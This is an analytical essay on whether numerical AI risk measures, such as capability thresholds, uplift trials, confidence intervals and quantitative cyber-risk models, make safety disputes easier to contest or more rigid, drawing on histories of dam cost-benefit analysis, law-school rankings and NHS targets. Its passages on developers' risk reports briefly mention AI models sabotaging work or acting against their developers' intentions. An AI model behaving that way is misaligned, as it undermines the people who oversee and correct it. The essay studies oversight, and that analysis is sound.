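# Does Quantifying AI Risk Make Safety Disputes More Contestable or More Rigid?

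## What an AI risk number is and what it takes to contest one

Quantification means turning something into a number by agreed rules of counting or measuring. Companies that build advanced AI models now quantify the dangers of their models. They publish how often a model broke into a practice computer network or answered questions about making a pathogen. They also set levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and rate the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place. Outside testers and lawmakers produce figures too.

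People who study risk numbers disagree about how they affect safety disputes. Some think a number gives critics something definite to challenge. Others think it keeps attention on whatever someone happened to measure and protects the decision behind it. A third view is that the effect depends on who can get the number and rework it.

### The numbers

The simplest AI risk number is a test score, the share of tasks that a model completes. A high score on written virology questions may tell you little about whether the model could help anyone in a laboratory. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it does.

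Uplift is a more direct measure of the danger. *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes it as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it. Researchers can study uplift without waiting for harm by running a trial. They give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, set both the same harmless stand-in task, and compare the results.

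A compute count is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is convenient because developers can calculate it early, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk". They would use it only to identify models that need closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act does roughly this with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

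That line is a threshold, a level fixed in advance that triggers extra scrutiny, safeguards or a halt when crossed. Safety documents contain two other kinds of threshold, which readers often confuse. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, while a risk threshold is a stated likelihood and severity of harm beyond which somebody judges the risk unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk, contains several capability thresholds. Its models would cross the threshold for automated research if, for example, they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons has no figure and depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Risk thresholds are common in older industries.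 Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. They also cite the British nuclear rule, under which a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

Harm depends on more than a model's ability, so the risk can change while the ability stays the same. A model that can write usable instructions for making a toxin has the same ability whether the developer keeps it on a locked server or gives it to the public, and whether ten people want to misuse it or ten thousand, but the risk differs in each case. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than ability thresholds for this reason, but they concede that AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to guide decisions. As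 a compromise, they advise a company to decide how much risk it would accept, draw up a risk model (a map of the routes from ability to harm) to find which abilities would push the risk past that limit, and then test for those abilities. In 2024 they thought companies were mostly asking whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and neglecting how probable that was.

Capability thresholds are the most common kind in practice, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the labels can be misleading. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for limits it defined by capability. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, note that some practitioners also count the matching safeguards as part of a capability threshold. Comparing companies' limits therefore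 requires checking what each company measures.

Anyone applying a risk threshold needs a probability to compare with it. Aviation regulators can estimate one from records of past failures. No such records exist for a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, so the estimate has to come from modelling and expert judgement, and two careful experts may reach very different figures.

Developers often publish a verbal rating instead of a number. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by the company's own models "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a stronger model rated a closely related danger "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of such risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger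 "Model 2"* (2026) reported. These ratings would fit either a doubling of the risk over those six months or a hundredfold increase.

Some of these ratings are based on numbers. Anthropic based its February rating of the risk from automated research, also "very low", mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The outside evaluator METR obtained the questions, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer available on the crucial question was "<50% chance". That answer is equally consistent with a 1% risk and a 49% risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

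*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's account of Anthropic's August report, describes how the company split the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions into separate terms. Each term multiplies the chance that a certain sort of misbehaviour exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would miss. For misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about, the three factors are "high", "low" and "low". Because these are words rather than numbers, a reader who thinks the harm should be "moderate" cannot work out how the product would change.

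### The documents

These figures reach the public in a few kinds of document. A model card is a developer's account of a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer version that developers issue with leading models. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological danger, among other topics. A risk report periodically assesses the risk from all of a developer's models and safeguards together, and Anthropic's policy is to publish one every three to six months. A regulatory filing is a document that a company must legally submit to a public authority.

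A term can mean different things in different documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense in its risk reports and addresses California's statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

### Five steps and three kinds of rigidity

A claim is contestable if an outsider can challenge it effectively. To do so, the outsider has to see the claim, see its basis, rework it, compel a reply and affect the decision.

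The claim is usually easier to see than its basis, which is the data, the test and the rule that leads from a result to a verdict. Companies have reasons, some of them good, to withhold parts of the basis. Anthropic's policy usefully describes when too much has been withheld, calling a risk report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

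Reworking a number can mean recalculating it with different assumptions or rerunning the whole test. Either way, the rule has to be precise enough to apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Most of the 166 experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify.

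The last two steps concern power more than information. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a thorough report but doesn't respond to questions about it has done only the explaining. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* offers a similar scheme, in which the actor gives its reasons and then a debate "may ensue", but publication doesn't guarantee that debate. American bank regulators ask for more. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* uses the phrase "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who also "effect appropriate changes", so even an excellent critique doesn't meet that standard if it changes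 nothing.

The steps can occur in a different order. A court may compel a reply, and that reply may reveal the basis for the first time.

A claim is rigid when it is hard to reopen. Attention can also be rigid, when people keep discussing what has been measured and neglect everything else. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worries that the August report's careful definitions of a few example threats encourage readers to treat those as "the threats that matter". He finds it odd that the core list left out cyberattacks.

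Rigidity of method means that people keep measuring risk the same way after the reasons for doing so have weakened. Compute thresholds are prone to this because they are set at a fixed number of operations, while better algorithms, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, may let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than people once thought necessary. Rigidity of decision means that the outcome stays fixed. For example, once a company has released a model and customers depend on it, new evidence may no longer put the release in question.

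Rigidity is a fault when it keeps a bad measure in place, but people also create it on purpose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Such a promise is useful only if the company cannot easily argue its way out of it later. Koessler and colleagues argue that firms have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set in advance takes away that option. They add that a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to skew its estimate of the risk.

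Anthropic loosened the arrangement in February 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", because people rationalise when rushed. He thinks companies should be able to relax their rules, since otherwise none would dare to write strict ones, but he wants the bar for changing them to be much higher than it is.

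### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company tests whether its model can break into a guarded computer network without human help. Its policy requires extra safeguards before release if the model succeeds at least 80% of the time. The model succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, or 70%, so the company writes "below threshold" on the system card and releases it.

The 70% is only an estimate of the model's underlying success rate, based on a small sample of 20 trials. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual textbook formula for this interval does badly on small tests. In the paper's simulations, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The formula breaks down at the extremes,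 giving an interval of 0% to 0% for a model that fails all 20 trials. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which gives 0% to about 16% for the same result.

The Wilson interval contains every underlying rate p for which the observed 70% lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.70 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

If the model's true success rate were exactly at the 80% threshold, the standard error would be √(0.80 × 0.20/20), about 0.089, and 1.96 times that is 0.175. The observed rate of 0.70 is only 0.10 below 0.80, so 80% stays in the interval. Solving for both ends gives an interval from 48.1% to 85.5%. A model that really did succeed 80% of the time would score 14 or lower in about one in five such tests. The company's below-threshold score therefore does not show that the model's true success rate is below 80%.

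An outsider can make that point only if the card gives enough detail. If it says only "below threshold", a critic has no figures to check. If it gives "70%", the critic still cannot tell whether the result was 14 out of 20 or 700 out of 1,000, and the larger sample would have given an interval of about 67% to 73%, which excludes 80%. If the card gives the numbers of successes and trials and the 80% rule, anyone can redo the calculation. Rerunning the trials requires the practice network, the instructions the testers gave the model, and probably a version of the model without its safeguards, all of which the company may withhold for sound security reasons. The calculation also assumes that the 20 trials were independent and equally hard, which a critic cannot check without access to the test.

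If the critic publishes the interval, the company may ignore it unless a contract, a regulator or a court can require a response. The company could respond by correctly saying that its policy refers to the observed rate, and leave its release decision unchanged. It could also run more trials. At the same 70% success rate, about 62 trials would have been enough to bring the top of the interval under 80%.

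All three kinds of rigidity could occur here too. The critics and the company may argue for weeks about the score of 14 out of 20 while nobody asks whether this network resembles a real one. The company may reuse the 20-trial test on its next model because it wants comparable results. And because the model is already on sale, a corrected figure may come too late to matter.

If the model had instead scored 17 out of 20, the observed rate would be 85%, which is above the threshold, and the policy would call for safeguards. But the interval would run from about 64% to 95%, so a company eager to release the model could argue that nobody has shown it to be over 80%. This is the same calculation an outsider could use to dispute a finding of "below threshold". A policy could prevent this argument by stating in advance which side gets the benefit of the doubt, for instance by requiring safeguards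 unless the whole interval lies below 80%. Under that rule, the original 14 out of 20 would have triggered safeguards, and the model would have had to score 12 or lower to be released without them.

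## The view that numbers make decisions easier to challenge

In the hypothetical network test, a critic could redo the calculation because the company had published the number of trials and the rule for passing. People who want more risk numbers hope critics will be able to do this more often. Their best historical evidence comes from the historian of science Theodore Porter, who examines why officials took up calculation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995).

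Porter argues that officials adopt explicit rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them, whereas officials whom everybody trusts can rely on their own judgement. A rule leaves less room for favouritism and gives outsiders some way to check the result. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, compares this with income tax. If a government asked citizens to pay a fair share, they would dwell on their own hardships, and if it let experts set each person's bill, people would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power. So tax authorities write detailed rules, accountants look for gaps in them, and the authorities write more.

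Experts have often resisted such rules. In Victorian England, accountants and actuaries fended off government attempts to standardise insurance firms' accounts, even after serious scandals. They asked the public to rely on their skill and argued that too much openness would cause needless alarm, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology. Leading American accountants also argued for professional judgement in the 1920s and 1930s, but they largely lost because regulators feared that investors would stop believing the accounts.

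Strict rules can also protect people with no influence. In the interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter and Florin discuss a welfare system in which a few people decide who gets benefits based on their own sense of who needs them. Porter thinks they may favour people close to them, and that applicants who seem different would do especially badly, even if nobody meant them harm.

### The Army engineers' dams

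Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted its figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of his book. The congressional committees overseeing the Corps seldom challenged it because their members wanted projects for their own districts.

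In 1936 Congress required the Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before the project could be authorised. Spending on water projects grew enormously in the same period, and so did the opposition. Electricity companies regarded public hydropower as creeping socialism, and railroads thought the government had no business building canals. Both fought the projects by disputing the Corps's estimates of benefits and costs. The electricity companies said the Corps had exaggerated the value of its power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. At congressional hearings, representatives of the railroads and utilities made the Corps explain how it sampled, how much freight it expected, how much shippers would save, and what interest rate it had assumed.

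The interest rate could decide whether a project passed. Suppose a canal costs $10 million and would save shippers $500,000 a year for 50 years. At 3% interest, those savings are worth about $12.9 million today, so the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.29 and the canal qualifies. At 5%, they are worth about $9.1 million, so the ratio is 0.91 and the canal fails. A railroad that could get the rate on the record could challenge that specific number.

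Other government agencies caused the Corps more trouble. The Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the dry West, and both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive required the job to be assigned according to the balance of irrigation and flood-control benefits. The agencies measured these benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Farmers had a stake in the result because Congress had written reclamation law to favour small farms, and local users would have had to pay a share of the costs.

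President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and Congress backed the Corps. The open fight lasted more than a decade, and the Corps eventually got the dam. In *Water Resources People and Issues*, a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history, an interviewee recalled that such struggles made people feel they were watching "just two bureaucracies fighting".

The agencies tried to end these feuds by agreeing on common methods. When negotiation failed, they looked for a justification in economic theory and hired academic economists to apply it. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, supervised the new rules. By 1966 politicians were fighting over the rules. According to documents published by the Eno Center for Transportation, 16 members of Congress wrote to President Johnson about the Corps' changing standards, and a White House bill would have let a new transportation secretary rewrite them.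 *Breaking The Golden Rule*, a history of litigation over the Corps, says that a decade later President Carter began his term by proposing to kill as many as eighty of its projects on benefit-cost grounds.

This is good evidence for a fairly modest version of the view. The utilities and railroads "won few battles", in Porter's words, so the figures seldom let them stop a dam. But they did get an account of how the Corps had reached its figures, and they made it much harder for the Corps to defend its discretion. Unlike most critics, they could afford their own experts, and Congress gave them hearings at which the Corps had to answer.

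### Critics with their own figures

Critics can also produce their own numbers. In *Statactivism*, Bruno, Didier and Vitale (2014) apply the title word to social movements' use of statistics, a long-standing practice in workers' movements. The special issue they edited, *Statistics and Activism* (2014), includes an article on a French group that campaigned about prisons after 1968. A rival count can be useful even when nobody has miscalculated. An official unemployment rate usually leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and a campaigner who publishes a rate that includes them draws attention to the definition.

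SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has done something similar with AI developers. Its *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes grading them from 0 to 5 on how well they identify risks, decide how much risk to tolerate, and reduce it. No company scored above 4, the mark for strong risk management, and they did worst on saying how much risk they would accept. A company that dislikes its grade can look up the criteria and dispute them. SaferAI concedes that it left out internal governance, partly to avoid double counting. But companies don't have to respond to a grade from a non-profit, and they can ignore it much more easily than the Corps could ignore a congressional committee.

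### Asking AI companies for their odds

The developers' own beliefs about risk are harder to examine. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks that five developers had in force or in draft in early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the review as the three writers' own opinion. Collman, Rogero and Brewer found that none of the frameworks provided for assigning probabilities. They invite any company that thinks the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low "to quantify those beliefs where others can see and critique them".

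Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, and how often its tests will miss a danger. They also want it to state how much risk it will accept and how it arrived at each figure. For example, Anthropic's framework at the time left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because nobody understood the ability well enough. In the same framework, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it had failed to evaluate posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage could justify the omission, but a lack of understanding could not.

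One objection is that critics would simply call any published number wrong. Proponents of this view reply, "That is, to some extent, the whole point." They aren't neutral, since they think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence and expect the companies' figures to look bad. The railroads weren't neutral about canals either, but their motives didn't make a question about an interest rate any less fair.

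SaferAI gives a sample conversation that its staff say is typical of many they have had. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because some attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and considers it acceptable, since doing nothing is at least as risky. The two could have argued indefinitely about whether the safeguards were adequate, but the 5% figure lets them see that they may disagree about the odds, about how much risk is tolerable, or both. An outsider can also ask what period the 5% covers, which neither person specifies. SaferAI complains that a capability threshold published without such reasoning gives critics nothing to dispute.

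Regulators' tolerance for risk varies more than their words suggest. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British commission judged a likelihood of one in a million a year acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss office judged one in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The British body thus accepted a likelihood a thousand times higher than one the Swiss body rejected. The rules cover different activities, which may justify some of the gap, but nobody could have seen the gap if both bodies had written only "acceptable".

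Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, partly because limits set this way can be compared. A regulator can state the limits for cyberattacks and for biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, whereas two capability thresholds may unintentionally allow very different amounts of danger.

The estimates are still the weak point. There are few past incidents to base them on, and nobody has thought of all the dangers. The relevant knowledge is also split, with companies knowing what their models can do and governments knowing more about who might misuse them. The choice of scope can also change an estimate. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A company measuring only the risk its model adds has to decide whether its baseline includes competitors' models. If every company assumes that its rivals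 will be reckless, each can call its own contribution small.

Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company could use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. It could also notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, when a risk estimate exceeds the threshold. If it had good reason to distrust the estimates, it could keep a capability threshold that they suggest is too loose. This is sensible, but it also gives the company a way to avoid tightening the threshold, and a critic would want to see the reason in writing.

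### From an attack scenario to a yearly loss

SaferAI has since tried to produce the missing estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The team first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, and the cyber study models nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. A critic can ask what the team dropped and why. The team favoured attacks that had been common, but past frequency could be a poor guide if AI makes new attacks practical. It also measures all harm in dollars, so an attack on a hospital counts for its economic cost.

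Next, the team breaks each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

It breaks the chance of success down further, into the steps that an attacker must complete, such as getting into the network and stealing passwords. It assumes that the attack fails if any step fails, so small differences in the chance of each step have a large effect on the result. Five steps with an 80% chance each give a 33% chance overall, while five steps at 90% give 59%. The model doesn't account for partial success, which is sometimes enough for real attackers.

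The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident reports, past cases and expert review. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it shows that a knowledgeable reader can catch an error in a specific figure.

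The team then connects the scenario to actual AI models by using scores from two tests as indicators. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. Several of the scenarios depend on how well a model can trick people, which neither test measures, so the team has to extrapolate from technical skill.

In the fifth step, experts translate scores into risk. They estimate how likely a criminal group using the AI would be to succeed at a given step of an attack, if a particular task were the hardest the AI could solve. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, discusses the answers with the others, and then revises. The team assumes that no safeguards work and attackers have full use of the model's dangerous abilities. A developer confident in its safeguards would surely dispute that assumption.

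Nine experts did this for one scenario. They differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than over the chance that a step would succeed. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a count of attackers has no upper limit. Still, researchers can use the disagreement to see where better data would help most. The team also used language models as simulated experts to cover all nine scenarios. The models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of total risk were lower and showed less uncertainty. A reader who distrusts simulated experts therefore has a specific reason to think the estimates for the other scenarios may be too low.

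Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

With a numerical estimate, a critic can change one assumption and see how much the result changes, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without AI there are 100 criminal groups, each making 10 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. With AI, the experts expect 120 groups, 15 attempts each, a 3% chance of success and $600,000 of damage per success, which comes to $32.4 million. A critic who accepts everything except the higher chance of success can change it back to 2% and get $21.6 million. Both sides can then see that this assumption accounts for $10.8 million of the estimate, and that the critic also expects the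 damage to more than double. A critic could not do this calculation with the "high", "low" and "low" in Anthropic's August report.

A numerical forecast is also much easier to prove wrong than a forecast that damage will rise "significantly". Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the recorded losses barely move, somebody can look for the mistake.

The cyber study estimated that the leading AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but it advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet. Its stated reason for publishing them is that experts can then "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Few other studies have attempted such estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a September workshop report, still describes only a small number of publications as the foundation of the field.

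SaferAI's *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also suggests one arrangement for challenging the numbers, in which developers would have to build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand. That would give AI critics something like the hearings that the railroads had, but only if the auditors were free to publish their findings.

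### Whether officials hide behind the figures

Porter's history also supplies the main objection. If weak officials adopt calculation because people distrust them, they may want it mostly as protection from blame. An official who can point to a ratio of 1.1 doesn't have to say he thinks the dam is a good idea. Porter writes that cost-benefit methods came in "to contain or bypass public debate", and that accountants make many judgements while appearing only to calculate. An AI company could use a score below its threshold in the same way. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the answer they want and make it look more plausible.

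Defenders of this view can reply that officials were better protected before numbers came into use. People once accepted the Corps's figures on authority, and the Victorian actuaries kept their methods private by telling the public to trust them. A rule also protects an official only as long as people believe the official is following it. Porter notes that critics could do real damage by showing that an economist had acted arbitrarily or creatively. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation got contradictory answers about the same river, neither could still claim that its arithmetic had settled the matter.

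Some safeguards could also make a convenient estimate harder to produce. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each part of a risk to different assessors, so that one judges how likely terrorists are to obtain a pathogen and another how likely they are to release it. An assessor who sees only one part will find it harder to steer the overall estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates, if they had the staff and the information.

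These replies work well against an official who fudges a calculation, but less well against one who follows an accepted method honestly and then treats the result as final. The Corps' critics got the rules tightened, but the stricter rules needed economists to apply them, and presumably to dispute them as well. Ravetz observes that when railroads opposed a waterway, the argument tended to shift from the details of the numbers to the quality of the experts presenting them. A railroad could hire its own expert. A family living where the reservoir would go could perhaps have argued over the price of their land, but if they didn't want to leave the valley at any price, correcting the Corps' estimate of the benefits would not have expressed that objection.

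## The view that numbers narrow attention and harden decisions

In the 1970s, the Yavapai people of central Arizona were in much the same position as that family. The Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build the Orme Dam, which would have flooded much of their reservation at Fort McDowell. The government offered to buy the land, but the Yavapai voted not to sell. They regarded it as part of who they were. A planner comparing the dam's costs and benefits could have recorded their refusal as a very high price or left it out, but either choice would have misdescribed it.

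Commensuration means expressing different things on a common scale so that people can compare or trade them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland, who studied the Orme dispute, and Mitchell Stevens argued in work published in 1998 and 2008 that it turns differences of kind into differences of amount. A planner who has valued farmland, flood protection and a homeland in dollars can add them up without anyone having to ask whether all three belong in the same sum. Building a common scale also takes a lot of work, since people have to agree on categories, collect data and settle the odd cases. Later users see only the result and easily forget that somebody decided what to count.

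Espeland and Stevens don't think commensuration is always harmful. At Orme, some of the Bureau's newer planners scored social and environmental effects that the dam's supporters had tended to leave out, and their comparison of the alternatives helped to defeat the project in 1981. The Yavapai won partly because the comparison included their loss, though in a form they probably would not have chosen.

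### Why law schools obeyed a ranking they disliked

Measuring people can also change what they do, an effect called reactivity. Espeland and fellow sociologist Michael Sauder studied it in American law schools, which U.S. News & World Report ranks every year. They relied mainly on interviews (the ABA Journal counted 137 with administrators and faculty members), but also visited schools and examined admissions figures.

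The magazine combined reputation surveys, entrance-test scores, graduate employment and spending into a single score, and law schools found ways to raise each part without improving their teaching. They moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some steered weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose test scores the magazine did not count at the time. Others gave their own unemployed graduates short-term jobs, or sent glossy brochures to the deans who voted in the reputation survey.

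Most deans disliked the ranking, and many signed a joint letter urging applicants not to rely on it. They went along with it because applicants, employers, donors and trustees all read it. Small, statistically random differences in score could move a school several places. A school that fell could expect weaker applicants the following year, which would lower its score again, so a random difference could lead to a real one.

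Sauder and Espeland, in *The discipline of rankings*, explain why law schools couldn't just fill in a form and carry on as before, as organisations often can when they need to satisfy outsiders. The pressure was seductive as well as coercive, because administrators feared a fall in the rankings but also took pride in a rise, and they gradually accepted the magazine's idea of a good school. Even resistance helped to entrench the system, since a dean who complains that the formula gives too much weight to test scores has already accepted that there should be a formula.

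U.S. News did change its ranking formula after the law schools at Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data in 2022, though it continued to rank them. But by then the ranking was more than 30 years old, and the schools that led the boycott had less to fear from it than almost any others. AI developers probably face less pressure from ratings for now, since few customers choose a model by its published risk rating.

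### Checking the paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power gives reasons to doubt that auditors will catch schools or companies that improve a score without improving anything else. Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they usually inspect its system of control, meaning the written procedures, records and signatures intended to show that somebody inside is watching. A factory may pass because its maintenance log is complete, even if the safety valve sticks. Managers learn which records auditors look for and rearrange the work to produce them.

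Power also noticed that when a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people tend to blame the particular auditors and call for more auditing. They seldom ask whether auditing could have found the problem, so their reliance on the method stays rigid even after it fails. Power argues mostly from cases and official documents, so his book is better at showing how empty checking can happen than at showing how common it is.

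There are signs of the same pressure in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews research on early audits and reports that many supposedly external ones were partly internal. The developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Such arrangements can favour quick quantitative tests that work on many systems over slower investigations of how people use a particular one, because an assessor with little time and a fixed fee will probably run a benchmark.

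### Three warnings about targets

The economist Charles Goodhart, the social psychologist Donald Campbell and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made different points, though people often quote them as if they had made the same one. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. Governments had noticed that the money supply and inflation moved together, and they tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply. He warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it for control, because the new policy changes the behaviour that produced the pattern.

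Campbell, who was interested in the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more heavily officials rely on an indicator, the more reason people have to corrupt it and the more they will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. If a school's funding depends on exam results, teachers may corrupt the data by changing answers, or harm the students' education by teaching nothing except the exam. Strathern, writing about the assessment of British universities, put the idea more briefly, saying that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. Many people wrongly attribute her version to Goodhart.

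The differences matter for choosing a remedy. Suppose an AI company treats a low score on a written virology quiz as evidence that its model is safe. Quiz scores may have tracked practical danger fairly well across earlier models. If the company removes the quiz topics from the training data, the score may drop while the model remains just as good at troubleshooting an experiment. That is Goodhart's problem, and it can arise even when everyone is honest. Campbell's problem arises if the testers stop trying hard to get good answers out of the model, or if the safety team abandons other work to concentrate on the quiz. An auditor might catch lazy testing, but Goodhart's problem calls for a different test. Strathern's conclusion holds in both cases, since a low score is no longer much evidence of safety.

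### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

The fullest evidence on targets comes from the English health service. From 2001 the government rated each hospital and ambulance trust (a local public body) from zero to three stars, based on about 50 targets and indicators. It published the ratings, and managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the effects of this system in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

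Under a target set in 1996, ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some trusts managed only about 40%. The target then became a key part of the star ratings, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, the health service's regulator at the time, examined individual response times. In unaltered records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as the response time goes up. Some trusts' records showed a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few calls just after it. The inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

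Small changes to recorded response times can be enough to meet a target. Suppose an ambulance trust receives 1,000 life-threatening calls and reaches 720 within eight minutes and another 50 in eight to nine minutes, for a score of 72%. If staff record 30 of those 50 calls as taking just under eight minutes, the score rises to 75% and the trust passes, though no patient got help sooner.

Trusts had other ways to improve the figure. They defined life-threatening emergencies differently, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. They also started the clock at different points. There were strong allegations that some had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where a vehicle can reach more people in eight minutes. The classification rules gave some patients in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases.

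Hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Officially they met it for 96% of patients in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been out within that time. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of coming in. Hospitals also had a 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed after an emergency admission, and some dealt with it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

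In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients without falsifying records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. According to the hospital's own incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the real number was probably higher. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had modelled the general problem in 1991. If an employer rewards only the measurable part of a job, workers spend less time on the rest, and this distortion remains whether the employer uses a few good measures or a larger set of poor ones.

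Bevan and Hood conclude that a minister who hears that a trust has met its target can't tell whether the trust is doing well, it neglected whatever nobody was measuring, it met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or someone altered the data. A regulator who hears that an AI model scored "below threshold" faces much the same uncertainty.

### How much of the improvement was real

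These failures don't show that the targets did more harm than good. At the end of March 2003, officially, virtually nobody in England had been waiting over 12 months for planned hospital admission. The shares were 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. England also increased health spending in those years, but manipulated records are unlikely to account for a gap this large. In 2006 Bevan and Hood said that nobody knew how much of the gain was genuine, because the government had never systematically audited the data. Bevan argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that care had really improved. He later wrote for the LSE that Scotland had caught up with England by strengthening accountability for meeting targets.

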